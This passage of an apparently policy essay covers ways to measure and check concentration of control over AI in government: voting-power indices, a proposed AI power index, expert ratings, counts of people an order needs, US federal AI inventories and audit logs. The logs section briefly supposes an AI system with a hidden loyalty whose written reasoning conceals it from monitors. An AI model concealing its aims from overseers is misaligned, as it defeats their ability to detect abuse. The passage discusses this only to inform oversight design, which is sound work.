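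New York's courts came to require something close to a power analysis. *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, recounts a 1967 ruling on two other counties in which the state's highest court adopted Banzhaf's view of voting power. The 1967 court observed that a legislator who represents 60% of the population and casts 60% of the votes has 100% of the power whenever a simple majority is enough. It refused to presume that a county's weighted voting plan was constitutional. Because nobody could reach a considered judgement on such a plan without a computer analysis, a board that wanted weighted voting had to produce that analysis. NYSAC's *Redistricting II* (2022), a presentation for New York's counties, still explained Banzhaf's index to officials. The ruling is a useful precedent for anyone who wants governments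 to analyse power before they act, but voting rules are an unusually easy case because they are written down and everyone can check the arithmetic.

The index counts every combination of votes equally, as if members voted by tossing coins, but *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* reports that election data contradict this assumption. In the 1993 case, residents of Nassau County quoted a 1989 Supreme Court opinion that called Banzhaf's method "an unrealistic approach" to deciding whether citizens have an equal voice. According to Nassau County's *History*, the judge ruled the whole board unconstitutional because it did not represent one person, one vote.

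*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover 2004), a history of the subject, distinguishes the power a rule gives someone from the power that person has once others' habits and alliances are known. The coin tosses are meant to measure the first, which is roughly what an assessor would call formal control. This measure is helpful for judging a constitution that has to last through many changes of government, but much less so for predicting what a particular minister could get away with next year.

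Felsenthal and Machover also warn against comparing a person's share of power before and after a rule change. Suppose a committee of three must be unanimous. Each member is decisive only if the other two both vote yes, which happens in a quarter of cases, and each has a third of the total power. Now the committee adds a fourth member and requires three votes out of four. Each original member is decisive in three-eighths of cases but has only a quarter of the total power. All three have gained power, but an analyst who reported only the shares would conclude that they had lost it.

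### A proposed index of power over AI

Most control over AI does not depend on votes. A supplier has no formal weight in a ministry's decisions, and no charter states how many engineers it takes to change a model. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a much broader measure in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025). They designed it to track how power shifts between the main groups that develop, use, study and regulate AI, and they hope policymakers will consult it much as competition authorities consult the HHI.

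They treat power as a relationship between two actors, A and B, so a single figure for a company's total power would mean little to them. For each pair they would record Dahl's four dimensions. In the case of the benefits agency and its supplier, these might be:

- **Bases**, the resources A could draw on. The supplier has the only system that works, and the staff who understand it.
- **Means**, the ways A can use those resources. The supplier can raise its price or threaten to end support.
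- **Scope**, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect. The supplier may influence the agency's contracts and how quickly it handles claims, but perhaps not who is entitled to a benefit.
- **Degree**, or Dahl's M, how much A changes the probability that B does a particular thing.

The paper also includes the cost to A of using its power and the cost to B. The text describes B's cost as the cost of complying with A, but a diagram describes it as the cost of refusing. If refusing the supplier's terms would mean two years of chaos for the agency, the supplier has a lot of power. If complying would be very costly for the agency, the supplier may have less, because the agency has a stronger reason to resist. An assessor should probably record both of B's costs.

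These six entries make up a profile of A's power over B, and B's power over A needs a separate profile. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These form 12 relationships, counting each direction separately, so even the simplest version of the index would need 72 entries. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are very mixed and suggest that the final version might divide the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the number of relationships to 156.

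To choose the indicators, they recommend a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of consulting experts over several rounds:

1. Facilitators recruit people from all four groups. They begin with their own contacts and those people's contacts, then deliberately look for the kinds of participants who are missing, such as staff of small companies.
2. An open session tests whether the index is a sensible idea at all and what it should cover.
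3. The participants answer questions about which actors to include, which indicators suit each dimension, where the data would come from and what to do when data are missing.
4. The facilitators summarise the ideas and how much support each one had. The participants see the summary and revise their answers.
5. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

Participants in a Delphi exercise are normally anonymous to one another, which is useful when the subject is power because a senior executive can't dominate the discussion simply by being senior. Anonymity would not stop a company's representatives from favouring indicators that make the company look weak, and answers that have stopped changing are not necessarily correct. As an example of an imperfect indicator, Kim and colleagues describe counting an organisation's press releases to measure its influence over the political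 agenda.

The paper sets out a concept and contains no scores. A handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre lists ten steps for building an index, and Kim and colleagues mainly address the first, developing the theory. They also offer an early judgement that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They infer this from cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models, which they describe as changes in the bases of power, though they warn earlier in the paper that treating resources as power is a common mistake. The judgement may well be right, but they reached it without needing the index's other dimensions.

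The index has two larger drawbacks for assessing a particular policy. It measures power that someone exercises, so it might miss power that a supplier holds in reserve. It also treats government as a single actor, so it might not change when the benefits agency's minister no longer needs the caseworkers. An assessor could still apply its dimensions to the minister, the caseworkers, the supplier and the auditor.

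### What expert ratings can add

Kim and colleagues cite Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) as a comparable project that relies on experts. V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, measures how democratic countries are, and some of its work is close to what a power-concentration assessment needs. For its index of judicial constraints on the executive, experts rate whether a government respects the constitution and complies with court rulings, and how independent the courts are. A similar index covers legislatures, including whether they question officials and would investigate wrongdoing by the executive.

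V-Dem generally asks at least five experts to answer each of these questions about a country, usually by choosing from a short list of described levels. Two experts who agree about a country may choose different levels if one is stricter, so V-Dem's statisticians estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is rather than simply averaging the answers. They do this partly by comparing experts who have rated several countries, and partly by asking experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert gives an imaginary court a 2 and another gives it a 3, the statisticians can allow for that difference when the two rate real courts. They then publish an estimate for each question with a range of uncertainty, and combine related questions into an index.

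This works less well if all the experts become stricter at the same time. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), argued that this might have happened. Expert-based measures showed democracy declining around the world over roughly the previous decade, but Little and Meng found little evidence of a global decline in indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They considered whether experts surrounded by gloomy news about democracy had started to judge the same conduct more harshly, or whether leaders had switched to subtler methods that simple counts miss. They did not deny that some countries had become less democratic, and they could not rule out a subtle decline everywhere, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming a global decline.

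Researchers from V-Dem, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement. Whether an incumbent loses, for example, is an imperfect guide to whether an election was fair, because an extremely unpopular incumbent may lose an unfair election and a popular one may keep winning fair ones. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time.

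The reply seems convincing about what simple counts leave out. On the day before President Yoon declared martial law, a count of elections would not have shown how many South Korean officers would delay an illegal order. But Little and Meng's worry is probably more serious for ratings of AI policy than for ratings of democracy. Experts on democracy can draw on more than a century of elections, while people who rate AI policies have only a few years of precedents and read alarming news about the subject every week. Someone who had just followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might judge an ordinary contract clause more severely than they would have a year earlier.

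An assessor who uses expert ratings could guard against shifts in the experts' standards by including the same imaginary agencies in every round. If the ratings of an unchanged imaginary agency get worse, the experts have changed their standards. The assessor could also ask for reasons that outsiders can check, and report some simple counts next to the ratings. V-Dem's own scores are too coarse to measure control over a single institution, since they describe whole countries and one benefits contract would not change them.

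### Counting the people an order needs

A more direct method is to count the people whose cooperation an institution needs. The smallest acting group is the fewest people who can make the institution carry out an order by cooperating, and the smallest blocking group is the fewest who can stop it from doing so by refusing together.

In a hypothetical country, an order to deploy troops domestically needs a minister and at least 40 of 60 commanders. After the government automates the command system, the order needs only the minister and any one of three administrators.

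| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest acting group | 41 (the minister and 40 commanders) | 2 (the minister and one administrator) |
| Smallest blocking group, apart from the minister | 21 of 60 commanders | 3 of 3 administrators |

The count of people needed to block the order excludes the minister, who can always block it by not giving it. Including the minister would make the count 1 both before and after the change. Without the minister, blocking the order used to take 21 commanders, because their refusal left only 39 who would cooperate, and it now takes three administrators.

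It is fairer to report the group needed to block the order as a share of the people who could refuse than as a number of people. Before automation, 21 commanders had to refuse, and now all three administrators must, so the share has risen from 35% to 100%. An assessor who looked only at the drop from 21 people to three would wrongly conclude that automation had strengthened the check, since it is normally easier to find three people than 21.

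How much this matters depends on the order. Suppose that each commander or administrator cooperates with the same probability q and decides independently. After automation, an order from the minister succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)³

Before automation, it succeeded if at least 40 of the 60 commanders cooperated, which follows from the standard binomial formula.

| Probability that each person cooperates | Order succeeds before automation | Order succeeds after automation |
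|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 76% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 30% | Almost 0% | 66% |

Automation makes almost no difference to an order that nearly everyone is happy to follow. It makes an enormous difference to one that half of them would refuse. Someone who evaluated the new system by its record on routine deployments would find no change in the minister's power, however many deployments she studied. (In this example the success rates are also the minister's M in Dahl's formula, because nothing happens if the minister gives no order.)

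Voting theory offers another way to avoid being misled by the blocking figure. According to Felsenthal and Machover, James Coleman proposed separate measures in 1971 of a member's power to prevent action and power to initiate it. The power to prevent is the probability that a member was critical, given that a proposal passed. If everyone decides by tossing a coin, a commander has a 36% chance of having been critical to an order that went through, and an administrator has a 14% chance. By this measure each subordinate has become less able to stop an order, even though there are far fewer subordinates. Felsenthal and Machover complain that later researchers largely overlooked Coleman's distinction, partly because both of his measures turn into the ordinary Banzhaf index once an analyst converts them into shares that add up to 100%.

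All these calculations assume that people refuse independently, which they rarely do. In Seoul, General Kwak's refusal may have followed that of his field commanders. Sixty commanders may refuse when they hear that others are refusing, but they may also all comply together. Three administrators who share an office and a manager might behave almost like one person.

The counts also leave out the possibility of replacing people who refuse. If all three administrators refuse, the minister needs to replace only one of them. If all the commanders had refused, the minister would have needed 40 willing replacements, which takes much longer and is hard to do quietly. The assessor therefore needs to know who can dismiss these people, and how fast.

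The organisation chart can also mislead an assessor. An engineer with the right password may be able to make the system act without the minister, which would reduce the smallest acting group to one, but a count of formal job titles would probably leave the engineer out. To check for this, the assessor could ask the agency's technical staff to trace who can change each setting.

### Indicators an assessor could use

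Even the corrected counts cover only one kind of order at a time, and they don't measure how easily an institution could change course afterwards. An assessor could add a few other indicators that each cover something the counts miss. None is an established statistic, and all are limited to some extent by secrecy or missing data.

| Indicator | What to record | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
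| Replaceability of suppliers | Time and money needed to move the work to another supplier | Contracts, bids from rival suppliers, a trial move of one system | Estimates are unreliable until someone tries, and the alternatives may all depend on the same model or cloud company |
| Share of functions automated | Percentage of tasks completed without a person who could stop them | Staffing records, system logs, interviews with staff | Counts all tasks equally, though a few may matter far more than the rest |
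| Breadth of access to the best models | Which organisations can use them, and how long others must wait | Developers' terms and release dates, lists of approved users | Access means little without the compute and staff to use it |
| Independent audit coverage | Percentage of important systems that an outside auditor examined in the past year | Audit reports, auditors' contracts | Counts an audit even if the auditor could not have stopped anything |
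| Time needed to reverse a decision | Days from a decision to go back until the old or a replacement process works | Drills, records of past failures, notice periods in contracts | Drills are expensive, and an old result becomes misleading as experienced staff leave |

The share of functions automated is probably the easiest of these measures to collect, but also the easiest to misread. One agency could automate 95% of its work, all of it routine letters, and leave every contested claim to caseworkers. Another could automate only the final decision to stop a payment, which is 5% of its work, and its minister would gain far more power than the first agency's. An assessor would do better to list the decisions that someone might want to abuse and record which of them a person can still refuse to carry out.

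The time needed to reverse a decision is harder to measure but is probably a better indicator of entrenchment. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude within 180 days gives a rough idea of how long a large institution may allow for such a change, but it is a deadline, not a measurement, and the department had unusual resources and strongly wanted to leave its supplier. A benefits agency that has dismissed its caseworkers might need much longer, since it would have to recruit and train people before it could pay anyone without the system. The agency could get a better estimate by running one office by hand for a week, which might also show that none of the remaining staff still know how to do the work.

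The assessor should report the five indicators separately, alongside her best estimate of what would have happened under the alternative policy. A single score would be quicker to read, but somebody would have to decide how many extra audits make up for an additional year of dependence on a supplier, and there is no obvious answer. Suppose the benefits agency signs up a second supplier in the same month that its last experienced caseworkers retire. The agency can now change its software supplier more easily, but it can hardly do without software, because returning to human decisions has become much harder. An average of the indicators could stay the same despite both changes.

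## Why do policymakers lack the evidence to measure control?

An assessor needs contracts, staffing records and logs to estimate how quickly the benefits agency could change supplier, or to find out who can alter its system's settings. The agency and its supplier hold most of these records, and some may not exist. Auditors and outside researchers have checked parts of the US government's inventory of its own AI, and their findings indicate how large the gaps can be.

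### What the federal inventory covers

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The latest list, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 entries a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Only about half of the 3,611 had reached the pilot stage or full use, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

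Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the inventory leaves out:

- everything at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies
- AI that forms part of a national security system at any other agency
- most basic and applied research
- the details of 20 common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents and writing code, unless they are high-impact

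Agencies may also leave entries out of the public version for any reason that would let them refuse a freedom of information request, but not to avoid embarrassment. The form covers who supplied a system and, for high-impact uses, whether people can appeal against its decisions, but not who can change its settings or how many staff it replaced. Even a complete inventory would therefore mainly help an assessor decide what to investigate.

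The federal government's public list of its AI uses is far from complete. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), closely examined the list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries, and the IRS had suspended its own quality reviews earlier that year after losing staff.

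Some uses of AI were missing even from the internal list. Criminal investigators had several contractor-supplied AI tools for gathering information online, and the officials responsible did not know the reporting rules applied. In another case, officials did not know that the company verifying taxpayers' identities was using AI. The agency had not yet checked thousands of contracting documents for other examples.

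Other agencies have had similar trouble. When GAO reviewed the inventories for fiscal year 2022, only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use they listed. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required risk-management information. The inventory also omits any use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

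Even the totals are uncertain. Brookings counted 41 agencies rather than 56 and reported growth of 69% rather than 105%. Its percentages imply about 2,130 uses in 2024, so it may have used a different version of that year's list.

### Secret uses and missing records

An assessor who knows how many uses are hidden can still calculate a range. Suppose she examines the IRS's 61 public entries and finds ten, or 16%, where one official can change the outcome and nobody else can refuse. If none of the 65 hidden uses is like this, the share of all uses is 10 ÷ 126, or 8%. If all of them are, it is 75 ÷ 126, or 60%. Agencies hide uses because they are sensitive, so the hidden uses probably differ from the public ones, and 16% may be a poor estimate of the overall share.

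She can't do even this for the Pentagon, because the number of hidden uses is also secret. Anthropic's Claude appears 25 times in the inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Claude's reported role in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was probably the most consequential use of it by any agency, but the inventory doesn't cover it.

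The best remedy is probably to publish counts without details. OMB has already set a modest precedent. When an agency waives some of the safeguards for secret high-impact systems, OMB still requires it to publish how many of those systems have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each. That rule covers the Pentagon but not the intelligence agencies, and the safeguards don't apply to national security systems. A similar count of all hidden uses would at least let outsiders work out a range.

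Contracts can also create gaps in the evidence. Forethought says that government contracts often require "zero data retention", which bars the supplier from keeping the government's prompts or the model's answers, but it gives no figures on how common these terms are. The terms protect state secrets and benefit claims if someone breaks into the supplier's systems. They also prevent the supplier from checking later whether an agency followed the supplier's terms of use. If the agency deletes its own copies too, a later auditor may find no record of unlawful instructions and report that there were none, even though the missing records make it impossible to tell. The agency or an outside custodian would need to keep those records.

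### Informal influence and unused power

Some influence is never written down. If a minister's adviser calls the benefits agency's supplier and suggests that the system is too generous, the log may show only that an engineer changed a setting. An assessor relying on the log would credit the engineer with power that belongs largely to the adviser.

Assessors can learn about informal influence through interviews. They could choose a few past decisions and ask several people separately who first proposed each one and who could have stopped it, which is how the investigator in Dahl's story discovered the head of sales. But people may be reluctant to answer or may misjudge their own position. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to 12 senior decision-makers about the formal and informal ways they could influence their institutions.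 A senator reported having little influence over the people he worked with, although respondents in very traditional bodies, including a national senate, felt able to make major changes. A public servant who worked on AI policy declined to answer most of the questions for "ethical, political, safety, and security reasons", even though the study was anonymous. The researchers call their study preliminary, and 12 responses can't show how common informal influence is, but the public servant's reluctance suggests that some of the people best placed to describe it will be the hardest to interview.

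Power that nobody has used yet is difficult to measure for a statistical reason. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier has never threatened to withdraw its system in 24 months. If the chance of a threat is the same each month and the months are independent, the largest monthly probability p that is reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

which gives about 12%. Two quiet years are thus compatible with a threat every eight or nine months on average. The months also aren't really alike, because a supplier has most reason to use its leverage when a contract is up for renewal or the agency is in a crisis. A long record of good behaviour in ordinary months says little about those.

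Examining the capability directly is better. An assessor can read the termination clauses, list the accounts with permission to change the system, and count how many people have to approve a harmless change that she asks an engineer to make to a test copy. These checks don't show whether someone would use the capability.

### What AI companies disclose

A power analysis also needs facts from AI companies, which mostly decide what to reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The index measures openness, not power, but some of its indicators cover facts an assessor would want, including a model's five largest government contracts and how the developer divides its compute between teams.

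The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. On average, companies disclosed 26% of the items on compute, 25% of the items on how much people use the models and for what, and 29% of the items on the models' effects, including who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted a report, half as many as the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information.

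Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, so the index has no score for either. They are two of the companies that matter most to a study of dependence, because Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries in the federal inventory and Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. Analysts who need shares of compute have to estimate them from outside the companies, which is one reason those estimates are so uncertain.

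The best remedy is to legally require companies to disclose a few facts that bear on control, and to let an outsider check them. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM is an imperfect example for other companies. It put the cost of its scored model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a frontier model may have more to lose by explaining how it built it.

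### Annual reports in a fast-moving field

Agencies had to submit their latest inventories by December 22, 2025, and the consolidated list came out almost four months later. By then the administration had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, so the 25 entries for Claude described arrangements that agencies were under orders to end.

The number of uses is also growing quickly, rising from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 at 11 agencies, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). If the number doubles every year and agencies abandon none, an 11-month-old list includes only about 53% of current uses. The missing uses are the newest and presumably run on more capable systems, so the list would tend to understate how much agencies have automated.

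Monthly inventories would be a poor solution, given that the IRS lacked the staff to check an annual one. A less demanding rule would require a short report within 30 days of any change likely to affect control, such as a new supplier or the removal of a step where a person could refuse. There is a precedent, since OMB already requires agencies to report waivers within 30 days.

### Indicators that people learn to satisfy

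Once people are judged by an indicator, they have a reason to improve the indicator instead of the thing it measures. If the benefits agency must show that it has two suppliers, it can sign a contract with a second one and never send it a claim. If it must show that a person makes every final decision, it can employ someone to approve a thousand decisions a day, which is too many to review properly.

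The definition of a high-impact use may invite something similar. The Biden administration's version covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's covers AI that is "the principal basis" for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the stricter category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, agencies justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. These reclassifications may all have been accurate, but an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards could now do so by having a person formally make the decision.

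An assessor can make this harder by changing the questions or testing without notice, for example by sending the second supplier a batch of claims for a day. But changing the questions also makes results harder to compare over time. The 2025 transparency index introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged, in order to stop giving points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model can generate text. The average score fell from 58 to 41, and it is hard to say how much of that fall reflects greater secrecy.

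Some of the drop in the average transparency score clearly reflects companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs revealed how much compute it had used to train its model, and in 2025 it did not. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored four companies for the first time, at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. A sensible compromise would be to keep a fixed core of questions for comparison and change the rest each year.

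### Did the policy cause the change?

Even with perfect data, an assessor would know only that control had shifted. The policy may have contributed little to that shift, because technology and markets also change, and governments adopt several policies at once.

Suppose a new procurement policy takes effect, and the time the benefits agency would need to replace its supplier rises from 60 days to 240. The policy appears to have added 180 days. But suppose a similar agency that the policy does not cover went from 60 days to 180 over the same period, because its software also became more complicated. Subtracting the second change from the first gives

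(240 − 60) − (180 − 60) = 60 days

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It gives the right answer only if the two agencies would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which nobody can observe. This assumption is more plausible if the agencies changed at similar rates in earlier years, which an assessor can check.

The ideal comparison would be with the same agency, at the same time, without the policy. The nearest practical substitute is to choose at random which offices adopt the new system first. If 20 of the agency's 40 regional offices do so, the two groups should differ mainly because of the system. This could work well for some questions, such as how quickly staff forget how to handle a claim by hand.

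For most of the policies that matter here, no fair comparison exists. There is only one White House, so researchers cannot compare it with a similar one that lacks the Super Intelligence Force. A federal order reaches every agency at once. Even when a policy covers only some agencies, the others stop being a fair comparison if a supplier responds by changing the product it sells to all of them. Agencies that volunteer to go first probably differ from the rest in other ways. Companies may also adjust to a policy before it takes effect, which makes the baseline misleading.

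When FedScoop asked whether the latest increase in the federal AI inventory came from better reporting or from new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, said it was probably both and also pointed to NASA, whose increase FedScoop had noted was unusually large. The next inventory may well show that agencies depend more on Microsoft, but readers could not tell from the total alone whether this was because the administration told agencies to drop Claude, because Microsoft added AI to software they already had, or because they had become better at filling in the form.

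An assessor can sometimes narrow down the possible causes. If the order against Anthropic was the main cause, the increase should be largest at the agencies that had used Claude most. If it is just as large elsewhere, something else is probably responsible. Where no such test is possible, she should report a range of estimates, often a wide one, based on different assumptions about what would have happened anyway.

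### Logs of what governments do with AI

Forethought proposes that governments keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. A useful log would show who gave each instruction, which version of the system received it and what the system did. Such logs would be up to date and would largely solve the problem of zero data retention. Forethought also argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people, because they record their reasoning as they work, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour and alert an oversight body. This seems right for ordinary cases, but if someone has built a hidden loyalty into the system, its written reasoning might not reveal it.

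Automatic flagging can also produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a department logs a million instructions a month, of which ten are abusive, and a program flags 90% of the abusive instructions and 0.1% of the others. It will produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. With fewer than 1% of the alerts real, the overseers could easily stop reading them.

A much smaller log would catch much of what matters. At the benefits agency, control shifts when someone changes the settings or the list of people who may alter them. There might be a few dozen such changes a month, few enough for one person to read. Such a log would miss abuse in individual cases, but it would contain no claimant's medical history and would be harder to reject because of its cost. If a government will accept only one kind of log, this is probably the one to ask for.

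### Audits, protected disclosure and public sources

Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. The IRS audit supports this, because GAO found tools missing from the agency's own list. Audits like this can correct the record, but they are too slow to prevent much. The IRS audit took almost two years, from April 2024 to March 2026, and the IRS issued a new AI policy while GAO's report was still in draft.

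Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) invites work on privacy-preserving audits of classified systems. Such an audit would let an auditor answer a particular question without seeing or publishing all the underlying information. For instance, she might run an agreed search inside a secure facility and report only that three people can change a system's targets without a second approval. That finding could be very useful to a legislature and would probably be of little use to an enemy. Someone would still have to check that the search covered the whole system.

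Logs and audits would not reliably capture the adviser's telephone call, so someone who knows about it has to come forward. Forethought wants the law to allow whistleblowers in national security to speak to Congress, but automation reduces the number of potential witnesses. In the earlier example, a minister who wanted to deploy troops needed 40 commanders before automation and one administrator afterwards. If each subordinate had a 5% chance of disclosing an unlawful order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so falls from 87% to 5%. Legal protection is still worth having, but even if it doubled each person's willingness to disclose, it would raise the chance after automation only to 10%.

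Outsiders can start monitoring public sources without anyone's permission. Forethought suggests an automatic tracker of executive orders, agency directives and procurement decisions, along with systematic freedom of information requests. Longview Philanthropy also wants someone to follow relations between governments and AI developers, particularly where one side applies pressure in private.

Wan and colleagues ran a small test of how well automated monitoring might work. They had an AI agent search for public information about the six companies that had not submitted reports, alongside a human team. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found for eight. It found almost nothing extra about the data and compute behind the models, partly, perhaps, because companies publish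 so little about them. People also had to check its findings, since some only looked relevant. (The agent ran on Claude, whose developer was one of the six.)

A tracker of government contracts could also miss AI purchases. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contract documents may never mention AI, because they describe the result the agency wants and leave the choice of technology to the supplier. Public monitoring therefore seems to work best for catching formal changes, such as a new directive, and to reveal little about how an agency uses what it buys.

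### Reporting who uses which capabilities

*New 80k problem profile* suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much compute, could help against several forms of power concentration. This is because someone who plans to seize power with a secret AI workforce needs compute, and so does a company that is outgrowing its rivals. If a developer had to report that 30% of its compute was serving a dozen of its own executives, outsiders could ask questions before anyone did anything illegal.

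Control is hard to measure in practice. Compute can be counted, but "capabilities" would need a definition that still made sense a year later. Total compute can also fail to show what it is for, since the same chips could be used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks. Companies would object that the figures expose their strategy, though rough figures might be enough. Amazon and IBM already disclose, to one significant figure, how many users in each sector have special access to their models. A developer could similarly report its internal use of compute in broad bands and make the exact figures available to an auditor.

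### Records as tools of surveillance

All of these records could help the people they are supposed to restrain. A full log of prompts, for example, would show which officials had asked an AI system whether an order was legal. If the military lawyers in Seoul had discussed their doubts with a chatbot whose logs the president's office could search, the president might have known whom to bypass before he gave the order. At the benefits agency, a minister could use the log to find caseworkers who kept questioning refusals. Officials who suspected this would stop writing down their doubts, so the log would weaken the check they provide and also make the evidence about it worse.

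Keeping records also creates risks for claimants and private users. A log of benefit decisions contains sensitive facts about claimants' lives, and a register of heavy compute users would give a hostile government a list that might include opposition parties and newspapers. Longview Philanthropy warns that tools for checking whether someone has tampered with a model, such as logs of its training data, could also help a state control how companies train models.

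It mentions two safeguards for government logs: limits on the purposes for which anyone may use them, and a requirement for a judge's permission to see them. Both would help, but a rule about purpose does little if the person who wants to break it also runs the archive, so it matters a great deal who holds the records. A body outside the minister's control could keep them, log every search, and delete the text of prompts after a fixed period while keeping the history of settings and permissions for much longer. A high threshold for reporting compute would exempt nearly every newspaper and political party but still cover the companies and agencies with the most capacity.

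## How can a policy be tested for effects nobody foresaw?

Even complete records describe only what has happened, but an assessor usually has to judge a policy before it takes effect. By definition, she can't list effects that nobody has foreseen.

An assessor can check whether any power a policy creates would stay visible to outsiders, open to challenge and reversible across many different futures. She can do this without predicting what would cause a shift of power, just as a building inspector can check that the alarms work and the doors open from the inside without predicting how a fire will start.

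At the benefits agency, the assessor therefore asks whether anyone outside the agency would see that the system's settings had changed, whether that person could get the change undone, and how long that would take. She doesn't need to guess why some future minister might want more refusals. A policy that passes this test could still turn out badly, but people could at least find out and change course.

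### Methods from other fields

Robust decision-making is a method for making decisions when nobody can agree on how likely different futures are. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it, and *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes it. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. Planners often choose the best plan for the future they consider most likely, but analysts using this method will accept a plan that does less well in that future if it does tolerably well in almost all of them.

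An assessor can do a small version of this on paper. Suppose four things about the benefits agency are uncertain: whether the minister is willing to break the law, whether any caseworkers still handle claims, whether the auditor answers to the minister, and whether there is a second supplier. With two possibilities for each, there are 2⁴ = 16 futures. Suppose also that an unlawful instruction is carried out only if the minister is willing to give it, no caseworkers are left and the auditor answers to her. That happens in two of the 16 futures, one with a second supplier and one without. An independent auditor would therefore prevent both failures, while a second supplier would prevent neither. This doesn't mean the risk is one in eight, because the futures aren't equally likely.

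The best evidence for the method comes from fields like water management. Lempert and Groves (2010) tested the plan of a water agency in Southern California and found that it did badly mainly when three conditions coincided: much less rain, less rainwater reaching the groundwater, and unexpectedly large cuts in imported water. But the agency had a numerical model of its water supply, and nobody has a comparable model of political power. It is also hard to show that the method leads to better results, because nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have done. And the method tests a policy only against futures that differ in ways an analyst thought to include.

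A premortem can help with that last problem. The psychologist Gary Klein described the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader asks the team to assume that its plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. A team at the benefits agency might be told that it is 2031, the minister has used the claims system to punish a city that voted against her, and nobody stopped her. Because everyone has been asked to explain the failure, a junior official who does so can't easily be accused of disloyalty.

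Klein cited 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. This seems to overstate the result. The researchers found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when told it was certain, but not that the extra reasons were right. In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people review a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, reduced their confidence in it more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is often healthy, but it doesn't show that people found the plan's real flaws.

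In an adversarial exercise, one team tries to defeat a plan while another defends it. In the US military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, a retired general, Paul Van Riper, played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that nobody could intercept them, and his missiles and small boats sank 16 simulated American warships. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. The exercise revealed a weakness that the planners had missed, but it also showed how easily organisers can set aside an unwelcome result.

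Some evidence suggests that role-play helps people predict what others will do. Kesten Green, who studies forecasting, gave people descriptions of real conflicts, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise them, and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list. People who only thought about the conflict were right about 30% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Groups who acted it out reached the real outcome about 60% of the time. However, choosing an outcome from a list is easier than discovering one that isn't on it.

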